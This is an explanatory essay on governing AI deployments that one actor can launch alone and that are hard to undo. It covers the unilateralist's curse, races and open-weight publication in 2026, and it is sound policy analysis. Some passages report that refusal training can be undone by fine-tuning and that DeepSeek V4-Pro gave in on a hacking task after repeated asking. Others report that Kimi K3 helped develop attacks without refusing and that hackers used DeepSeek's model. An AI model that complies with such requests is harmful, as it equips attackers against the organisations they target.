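# Governing AI deployments that one actor can launch alone and that are hard to undo

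## What makes a deployment unilateral and hard to reverse

A unilateral deployment of artificial intelligence (AI) is one that a single company or state can begin without the consent of the others it affects. Deploying a system means putting it to use, whether the developer sells access to it, publishes it for anyone to download, or uses it only inside the company (internal deployment). A deployment is hard to reverse if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost so much or take so long that the first decision is in practice final.

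Decisions that are either unilateral or hard to reverse, but not both, are common and mostly harmless. Companies launch products every day without asking anyone and withdraw the ones that fail. Parliaments make decisions that bind for generations, usually after years of argument among the people who will live with them. Decisions with both properties are more dangerous. When one actor decides alone, the remaining protection against a mistake is the chance to correct it afterwards, and an irreversible deployment removes that chance. Governments and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, sometimes face such decisions. Many proposals for governing them aim at shared control, in which no single party can launch or continue a deployment against rules that the others have agreed. Much of the theory behind these proposals comes from the study of auctions,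 climate engineering, investment under uncertainty and the causes of war.

### Degrees of both properties

Few developers act entirely alone. They depend on chip makers, electricity suppliers and a home government that could order them to stop. Each of these could veto a deployment, but only if it learns of the plan in time and is willing to act. A deployment is more unilateral when fewer parties can veto it and when more of the people it affects have no veto. The same launch can therefore look like a joint decision to people inside a country and a unilateral one to people outside it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) make this point about law in general in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*: if every actor defers to its own national law, the nations become the actors, and the nation that judges a project most favourably is the most likely to permit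 it.

Reversibility varies even more. A model served over the internet is relatively easy to reverse. Users send requests and receive answers, while the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore end all use of the model by switching it off. But this doesn't undo the effects the model has already had. Software it wrote keeps running, and firms that built their business on it have to rebuild.

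A published file of weights is much harder to undo, because every copy runs without the publisher's help and nobody can recall the copies. Secrets can't be recalled once published either. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, a magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought that nuclear secrecy did more harm than the knowledge would. A lead in power could be harder still to undo, though this case is more speculative. Some AI systems might give their owner so large a military or economic advantage that nobody else could make the owner change course or switch the system off, even though it would still have an off switch.

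A deployment that is reversible at first can also become irreversible over time. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, which then had virtually none in the wild, because he thought that a few "could do little harm". For a while a few men with guns could presumably have undone his decision, but the population grew until rabbits were destroying large areas of farmland. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a political version of this problem. A technology company the size of Google or Apple can roll out an innovation to a great many people at once. If most of them like it but it harms a large class of others, for instance by automating an entire profession, regulators are unlikely to get rid of it afterwards, even though the engineers could still switch it off. Armstrong thinks smaller companies have less to worry about,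 since regulators can more easily undo what they have done.

The problem remains even when an action can be fully undone. Bostrom and colleagues note that undoing it uses resources, that harm may occur before anyone notices, and that actors who disagree may waste effort by repeatedly starting and stopping the action.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the actor with the most optimistic estimate of its value decides whether it happens, so harmful steps happen too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse and introduce it with a hypothetical case. A group of scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally makes a variant of the virus that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people design defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publication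 is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread widely.

In their model, N actors each consider the same project, and none of them knows its true value to everyone, V\*. Each actor's estimate is V\* plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and each goes ahead if their estimate is above zero. The error's cumulative distribution function, F(x), is the probability that the error is below x. If V\* is negative, a given actor wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*), and at least one of the N does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

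Suppose a project has a true value of −1, and each actor estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An actor goes ahead only if the error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time, so one actor with sole power over the project correctly holds back 84% of the time. If five actors each have the power to go ahead alone, the chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the project goes ahead 58% of the time. The risk rises only because more actors can launch the project, since each is as cautious and well informed as before. If the project needed a majority of the five, it would go ahead only 3% of the time.

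| Whose approval the project needs | Chance it goes ahead if its true value is −1 | Chance it goes ahead if its true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| The only actor able to launch it | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | over 99.9% |
| At least three of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five | about 0.01% | 42% |

The right-hand column shows the reverse of the curse, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. A unanimity rule lets a good project, worth +1, go ahead only 42% of the time, because each of the five has a 16% chance of wrongly objecting and one objection is enough to block it. In their example from Norse myth, the underworld would have released the god Baldr if every object in the world had wept for him, but one giantess did not. Treaties that every signatory must ratify have the same weakness, as does the veto held by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Anyone who designs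 shared control for AI has to balance the risk of approving bad projects against the risk of blocking good ones, and in this model a simple majority does well on both.

In the model, the curse arises even though every actor wants the common good and every estimate is right on average. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. The average of many independent estimates lies close to the truth, which is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result in favour of majority decisions. But with five actors, the highest estimate exceeds the truth by 1.16 on average, so the top estimate for a project worth −1 is typically slightly positive. With twenty actors, about the number of nations that Bostrom and colleagues imagine being able to cool the planet, the bad project goes ahead 97% of the time.

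Plainly terrible projects rarely go ahead. At a true value of −2, the chance that at least one of five actors proceeds falls to 11%, and at −3 it is below 1%. But the risk depends on the size of the harm relative to the spread of opinion. If the errors were three times as large, a project worth −3 would go ahead as often as one worth −1 does with the smaller errors. Armstrong therefore expects the curse to be worst for rare disasters, where data are scarce, conclusions depend on models and actors disagree widely.

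The assumption that actors err independently deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. If all five actors read the same three reports and made the same mistake, they would behave like a single actor, and the chance of a launch would drop from 58% back towards 16%. Under a majority vote, the chance would rise from 3% towards the same 16%, because voting reduces error only to the extent that the actors' judgments differ.

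### Remedies, and the case for dissent

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor who can launch or spoil a project alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. They give three ways to follow it. The first is for the actors to discuss their data and reasoning, which may make their estimates converge. This fails when the actors cannot identify one another, when sharing the information is itself dangerous (as with the virus), or when people who have heard all the arguments still disagree.

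An actor who cannot talk to the others can still take their likely judgments into account. Careful bidders at an auction lower their bids to what the item would be worth if everyone else had bid less. A potential unilateralist can likewise ask what the project would be worth if all the others had considered it and declined. Suppose that project values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that estimates carry errors of the same size. With two actors, each should then act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1. If four actors face a project worth −1, using this threshold instead of acting on any positive estimate cuts the chance of a launch from about 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. In practice, an actor would have to know how many others there are and trust them to use the same threshold,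 and Bostrom and colleagues concede that people fall well short of the reasoning this requires.

The remaining remedy constrains what actors do without trying to change what they believe, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that gives the decision to a single person or group will work. Even letting the tallest person decide would cut the chance of the bad launch in the five-actor example from 58% to 16%, though nobody would accept that rule. More plausible rules are to obey existing laws and customs where these already block solo action, to hold a majority vote, or, if no vote is possible, to imagine one and respect its likely result. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, the splicing of genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium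 held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research.

Who should vote on launching a project is an open question. A vote among those able to launch it is easy to organise, but it leaves out everyone else the project affects. It may also be skewed towards launching, since some parties lack the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea and never prepared for it. For example, a vote among frontier AI developers would leave out every company that declined to become one. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that if a nation wants a vote on a shared decision but intends to go ahead whatever the result, the others have grounds to exclude it.

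Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that conformity blocks useful dissent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to them presumably thought a leak wrong, so a vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest, and that a vote that included outsiders might have favored the leak. They also allow that unilateral action may have done more good than harm, if earlier societies were so deferential that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of dissent.

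*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, takes that concession further. Its examples include Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. The essay argues that dissenters are already held back by the urge to agree with the group, loyalty to friends, punishment, and the difficulty of finding a better way of doing anything, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Where real danger exists, as with weapons technology, it claims that the harms are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. In the comments, one reader objected that the curse is good "until it suddenly isn't", because recent technology can have effects that cannot be corrected later. Another wanted people to form their own views of the world, since agreement among people who think alike proves little, but to combine those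 views when acting instead of acting independently.

The forces that the essay lists separate acceptable dissent from dangerous dissent better than reversibility does, since nobody could have recalled the Pentagon Papers after Ellsberg leaked them, any more than a published model. Ellsberg, Tubman and Semmelweis opposed institutions that could punish them, which discouraged rash action. A company with a new model faces much weaker pressure of that kind, and expects revenue and prestige if it launches. Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the safeguards that institutions provide. He thinks a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because a long series of trials exists to catch the problem later, and that no city will dim the sun by itself, because states have learned to negotiate about such things. Extra caution matters where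 society has no protective measures in place, and in 2016 he named future AI, explicitly excluding the AI of the time, as a case that is new, poorly regulated and exposed to extreme risks.

### The free driver

The unilateralist's curse is a problem of mistaken estimates. One reader of the LessWrong essay observed that the argument does not apply when the actors have different ideas of the common good. If they want different things, the one who acts may have correctly judged that acting serves its own goals.

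*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) gives an economic model of this problem. When an action is so cheap that cost hardly matters, and some people want much of it while others want little or none, the party that wants the most sets the level for everybody, and everyone else gets more than they want. Weitzman calls that party the dominant free driver. Most environmental problems involve free riders instead. Cutting emissions is expensive and everyone hopes that others will pay, so too little happens.

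His example is solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight away. The method that has received the most attention is releasing reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, cooling the Earth's surface by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Weitzman puts the cost of offsetting the century's projected warming at around eight billion dollars a year, which any determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford. A country whose harvests were failing in the heat might want a lot of cooling. Others might fear the side effects, which could include uneven cooling, a more variable climate and acid rain, according to a United Nations brief (2025).

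Whether a deployment is reversible depends on who wants to reverse it. Temperatures returned to their earlier level after Pinatubo, so a country that stopped its cooling flights could presumably expect much the same, at least before the world had come to depend on them. Other countries would need a way to warm the planet on purpose, which Weitzman assumes is difficult. If they could do it freely, his model would have no settled outcome, because each party would keep undoing the last one's choice. Since they can't, the party with the most extreme preference determines the outcome. An AI model served over the internet is similar, since its developer can switch it off but a worried government on another continent cannot.

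Weitzman proposes requiring a supermajority vote to increase geoengineering. He assumes that a unit too much hurts more than a unit too little, and he gives the excess a relative weight of λ and the shortfall a weight of 1 − λ. He then proves that, if everyone has the same two weights, total loss is smallest at the level reached by a voting rule that requires a share λ of the votes for any increase and only 1 − λ for any decrease. He suggests a λ of three quarters. Suppose five nations of equal size would like levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. If each can act alone, the level will be 10, the free driver's choice. Under the three-quarters rule, four of the five support a rise from 0 to 1, which is enough, but only three support a rise from 1 to 2, so the level settles at 1. With weights of ¾ and ¼, the total loss is 25.5 at the free driver's level, 4 with no geoengineering and 3.75 at the level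 chosen by vote.

Weitzman calls his proposal naive. Nations rarely accept that a vote binds them, and his result depends on everyone weighing excess and shortfall alike. Still, the model shows why discussion, the first remedy for the curse, does little here. Shared data can bring down an inflated estimate, but it will not persuade a country to want the weather its neighbour prefers. A developer that expects to profit from a launch and also overrates its safety has both problems, and frank discussion with its rivals would correct only the safety estimate.

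McLaren and Corry (2024), in *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed*, call the existing rules and norms on solar geoengineering patchy. In 2019 Switzerland, supported by a dozen other countries, asked the UN Environment Assembly to prepare an assessment of the technologies and how to govern them. The Salata Institute's *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution* reports that the parties could not agree and the draft was dropped by the end of the meeting. Switzerland tried again in 2024 with a proposal for an expert group. According to McLaren and Corry, negotiators reduced it to exploring options for a voluntary repository of existing scientific information, but could not agree on that either, and Switzerland withdrew it. Legal Planet's *Countries failed to agree first steps on geoengineering* (2024) reports that African states wanted the assembly to go further and recognise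 calls for a moratorium, in line with their environment ministers' demand in August 2023 for a global mechanism for non-use. Private bodies have since taken on some of the work. In February 2026 the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026), with scientific, policy and civil society organisations, announced a platform on the governance of solar geoengineering research, but neither the platform nor the existing rules give anyone the power to stop a country determined to deploy the technology.

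### The value of waiting

Even when only one actor can deploy, so that there is no unilateralist's curse and no free driver, irreversibility gives that actor a reason to hold back. Waiting lets it learn more before making a choice it can't undo. Economists who study investment call this benefit the option value of waiting.

Suppose a deployment has a 70% chance of turning out well, worth +10, and a 30% chance of turning out badly, worth −15. Deploying now has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5, so a developer who compared it only with never deploying would deploy. But suppose the developer could also wait and learn which case is real, losing 1 in either case from the delay. The developer would then deploy only in the good case, which avoids an expected loss of 4.5 and makes waiting worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If waiting had only a 50% chance of revealing the truth, and the developer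 otherwise faced the original gamble, it would still be worth 3.75. Waiting is better than deploying now if that chance is above about 22%.

Waiting has the advantage only because a bad launch is hard to undo. If the developer could withdraw a bad launch for a total loss of 2 instead of 15, launching now would be worth 6.4, more than waiting. The two options have equal value when the loss from a failed launch is about 3.3. A developer who can withdraw a launch with little loss can also use it to find out whether the launch is bad, which is a reason to prefer a small, revocable release to either a long delay or a large, permanent release.

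Waiting is worth less if a rival may deploy first. If that happens, the developer faces the same gamble through the rival's deployment, and also loses 5 for coming second and 1 for the delay, for a total of 2.5 − 5 − 1 = −3.5. If the chance of this is q, waiting is worth 6 − 9.5q, which beats acting now only while q is below about 37%. With no penalty for coming second, the threshold would rise to 78%; with a penalty of 20, it would fall to 14%. With the penalty at 5, two careful developers who each see a 40% chance that the other will deploy first will both deploy immediately, each doing what the other feared.

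Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a continuous-time version of this race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Earlier models of competition over inventions limited the loser's damage to the money it had invested, and some predicted that both sides would delay. In Tan's model, a failed deployment ruins the follower as well as the leader. Because the catastrophe appears in both players' payoffs, it cancels out of the comparison between moving and waiting, so a larger catastrophe does not slow the race. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy even though the expected result is negative.

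The toy example reproduces this and shows what it depends on. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −15, acting now is worth −23. Waiting is worth −29 if the rival is certain to deploy, so the developer takes a gamble it knows to be terrible. The difference is 6 whatever the size of the disaster, because a larger disaster lowers the value of both options equally. If the rival might hold back, that is no longer true, and a larger disaster makes waiting look better: at −100, waiting wins as long as the chance that the rival moves first is below 83%, compared with 37% at −15. Tan states that the model takes the opponent's acceleration as the default. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) instead look at the stage before the race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable when the expected harm from misaligned AGI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend, exceeds the advantage of being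 first. Neither paper is evidence about how real developers behave, but together they suggest that beliefs about the rival matter more than beliefs about the danger, and that measures which make second place less painful could do as much as warnings. Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage of an unsafe deployment and sharing the winner's prize.

### The commitment problem

The natural way out of such a race is a deal to wait, but deals can fail because of what Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer the bargain to a fight, but at least one will have reason to break it and cannot bind itself. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a credible promise, and repeated dealings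 do not help, because the one who trusts wrongly is killed. States face the same problem when attacking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose that whichever side attacks first wins with a probability of 70%, and that each side loses the equivalent of 15% of the stakes by fighting. Each then expects 55% from a surprise attack, and no division of the stakes gives 55% to both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been so large. He finds preventive war more common, in which a declining state attacks because its rising rival cannot promise to refrain from using its future strength. Powell (2006) traces both kinds of war to a large and rapid shift in power, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, another LessWrong essay, applies the argument to states that see a rival close to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people. Possible solutions are outside enforcement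 and commitment devices, which penalise a party for breaking its word or remove the option altogether. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), perhaps the most common device that one party can use alone is to take an action that is hard to reverse.

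## Publishing the weights of a capable model

A company can usually publish the weights of an AI model without anyone else's consent, and anyone can then download, run and alter the model. These open-weight models are rarely open source in the full sense, though the weights alone are enough to run them. The training data and training code stay private, as the newsletter ChinaTalk notes in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

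### Why publication is final

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for misuse, run classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous questions or answers), ban users, fix safeguards that have been bypassed, and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

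Once a model's weights are on a public site such as Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, other people can store them and pass them on. The copies can run without sending anything back to the developer, so the developer can't tell who is using the model or for what. Both a hospital with confidential records and a criminal may choose an open model for this reason.

The safeguards inside the weights don't last either. Developers teach a model to decline harmful requests by training it on examples of refusals, and anyone who has the weights can undo this by training it on examples of compliance. Classifiers are even easier to avoid, because a user who runs the model privately doesn't have to install them. If the developer later invents a better safeguard, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch.

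In recent tests, evaluators hardly needed to remove any safeguards. AISI found that V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after being asked again a few times. The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the model helped to develop attacks without refusing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If those hackers ran their own copies, DeepSeek could not cut them off.

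Ordinary open-source software has a better record than open-weight models because outsiders who read the code find flaws, and everyone benefits from the fixes. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, by the European think tank CFG, argues that the two aren't comparable because users can easily remove the protections from open weights.

### Who publishes, and why it pays

Most of the capable open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Xiaomi, France's Mistral, and the American companies Meta, Google and OpenAI also publish weights, though the American companies keep their strongest models closed. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads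 on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. By April 2026, Chinese labs handled more than 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

Giving away an expensive product can make sense for a company that trails the leaders. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gave up revenue and gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world. Other companies publish weights to help a different part of their business. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, in the Hindustan Times, points out that Meta's open models undercut its closed rivals without reducing its advertising income, and that Nvidia has a wider market for its AI chips if many small builders need them.

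Customers gain from lower prices, because any company with servers can offer the same open model. At the developers' advertised prices, one of AISI's longer hacking tests cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. Customers who run an open model on their own hardware also keep control of their records. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give twenty million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. This was possible because OpenAI stored the conversations on its servers. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* uses the case to explain the demand for models that customers can run themselves.

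The publisher and its customers collect most of the benefit, while the organisations that hackers attack with the model have no say in the decision. This makes publication a free-driver problem, in which the company willing to publish the most capable model sets the level of access for the whole world and its competitors' restraint changes little.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The danger of a release depends on what the model can do, and open models have so far trailed the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. The average difference in score was 8 points,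 about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the results and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them, which favors open models. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Their margins of error overlap so widely that Epoch's test could treat them as level. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months.

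Epoch gives two reasons why even this may be too short. Closed developers don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. But it also notes that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies whose versions may perform worse.

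AISI tested only hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those that need over ten years' experience. It also ran models on simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", requires a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on the separate tasks, but on the networks it only got as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

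Epoch AI has since measured hacking ability with its own index. Its *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model on that index in October 2026, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Comparison | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Overall ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
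| Hacking, DeepSeek V4-Pro on separate tasks (AISI) | 5 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 on separate tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 on simulated networks (AISI) | just under 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 on a combined index (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concluded in July that the gap had narrowed since 2025. Epoch's later figure is higher than most of AISI's, but the two organisations use different tests, so the difference is weak evidence that the gap has widened again.

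### The jump of April 2026

In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. If open models trail closed ones by the measured four to seven months, open weights of similar ability would arrive between August and November. AISI warned against relying on this estimate because its results could not show whether open models would make as large a jump.

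The evaluations published by the end of October don't show an open model at that level. Kimi K3, released in July, set a new record for open models on hacking but was far behind the leading American models in the joint British and American test. In the part of that test that used 41 flaws found since 2023 in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 failed at the hardest stages of turning them into attacks. GLM-5.3 followed in August, and a lag of six to seven months puts it level with the closed models of January or February. The same lag counted back from Epoch's October report would reach March or April, the very edge of the jump.

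On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. Mythos Preview had attracted attention in April for discovering hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Discovering a flaw is harder than exploiting one whose fix is public, because the fix shows where to look, but users still waiting for the update are just as exposed to an attack. Some of what alarmed people in April had therefore reached open weights roughly on schedule, at least for attackers who can act before users receive an update.

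The August-to-November estimate also assumed that developers would keep publishing whatever they could build, but in November several did not. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba presented the newest model in its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights. Since then, the lag has depended on what companies choose to release as well as what they can build, so a Chinese developer could reach the level of Mythos Preview without any open model doing so.

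These decisions suggest that the free-driver problem is less hopeless for open weights than it looks. Few companies can train a model close to the frontier, and most of those that publish them answer to one government, which had been signalling concern for months. A company also loses less by holding back if its main rivals do too. But the restraint has lasted only a few weeks, and a single company could undo it by returning to full publication.

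### Controls before and after release

The decision to publish is a developer's last chance to prevent harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which risk assessment and demonstrated safety determine how open a release should be. Evaluators would have to test what a determined user could turn the model into, since its behaviour with safeguards intact is weak evidence of how a retrained copy would behave. They would also have to test it before publication. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had published the weights, too late for any result to change the decision. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Such warnings help with flaws already found, but the model could still exploit new ones, as the Firefox result shows.

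In a staged release, the developer first hosts the model online, where it can still withdraw access, and then publishes the weights if nothing goes wrong. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, which left eleven days for problems to appear. A hosting stage of several months would reveal more, but the developer would lose some of the attention that a quick release brings. The developer would also have to be prepared to cancel publication if the results were bad.

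Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text on dangerous subjects from the training data, so that an attacker would have to teach the model the subject instead of just undoing its refusals. This seems better suited to biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in recognisable documents, than to hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming. A user can still give a filtered model the missing documents to read. Tencent and Moonshot also tried to weaken particular abilities while leaving the rest intact. How much their changes help depends on how easily users can train those abilities back in.

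Computer chips limit who can train the next model. According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), and China remains short of chips. Restrictions on chip sales may therefore lengthen the lag. They do less to limit the use of a model that is already public, although its size still limits who can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. That is about eleven times the 128 gigabytes of memory in the best-equipped AI laptops of 2026, which can run models of around 120 billion parameters.

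Most people who want to use the largest open models must therefore rent servers, and server companies could check their customers and refuse suspicious ones. These checks would stop casual misuse more reliably than misuse by a state or a well-funded criminal group, which can buy its own servers. The protection is also temporary. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year or less.

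Open models can be built partly from closed ones through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of building K3 this way from the answers of Anthropic's Claude Fable. If distillation accounts for much of the open models' progress, closed developers could slow that progress by detecting the accounts that collect their models' answers. But the technique is common throughout the industry. According to the Hindustan Times, nearly 150 companies signed a letter that defends distillation and opposes new restrictions on open weights. OpenAI signed it, although it has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms.

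### Export law and free speech

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. Export licensing requires an exporter who can be told not to transfer a controlled item to a foreigner. A developer about to publish a model's weights fits that description. Once thousands of people in dozens of countries have the file, regulators can no longer contain it by stopping a single transfer.

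American law has so far targeted closed models. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on certain closed weights, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic could comply because it ran both models on its own servers. Export law therefore works best on the deployments that are easiest to reverse.

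China is considering a rule that would apply before publication. In July 2026 its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, with options that went as far as barring public release, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). On 16 October the ministry proposed that companies should need a licence to export the weights of any model that meets one of three conditions:

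- it took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

As of 20 October, ChinaTalk knew of no released Chinese model that met the first condition, but it knew of four that met the second, including Kimi K3. The third could apply to almost any model, because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

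China's proposed export controls exempt technology that is already public. The exemption reflects the fact that nobody can recall a published model, but it also rewards companies that rush to release their weights before the controls take effect. The controls might not stop later releases either. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in Global Times, reports that a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences for some exports involving open-source development. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, but it is unsettled which activities this covers, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). On 3 December, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described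 the licensing rules as a proposal.

A similar rule in the United States would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government forbids a publication in advance instead of punishing any harm afterwards. Requiring a licence to publish weights would be a prior restraint if weights are speech, but the government has much more freedom to regulate them if they are closer to a machine part. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. In other licensing cases, courts have looked for precise criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. A test as vague as China's third condition would probably be hard to defend, while a licence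 that depended on measured hacking ability would be easier.

### Openness and the concentration of power

Supporters of open weights value the permanence that worries their critics. If only a few companies hold capable models, those companies and their governments decide who may use them and on what terms. Nobody can switch off a copy that a university or a foreign government runs on its own machines. The Hindustan Times argues that open weights free countries from a supplier whose government could shut down a national capability overnight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument about citizens and their own governments. In its view, restrictions on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security.

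Much of the world's public investment in AI already relies on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their approach, 17 start from scratch, 19 build on an existing open model and 4 do both. More than half therefore use existing open models and would suffer if capable new weights stopped appearing, and none of these governments has a say in what Chinese companies publish. When Beijing announced its proposal, CNAS asked in the title of an October 2026 analysis whether the door on open weights was closing. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, by the columnist Thorbecke, concluded that China was not stopping the release of open weights but was making clear that it could.

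This is still a weaker form of dependence than a subscription to a closed model. A country that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, and could lose access only to later versions. That loss would matter more over time as the old model fell behind, and CFG warns Europe that adopting Chinese weights uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

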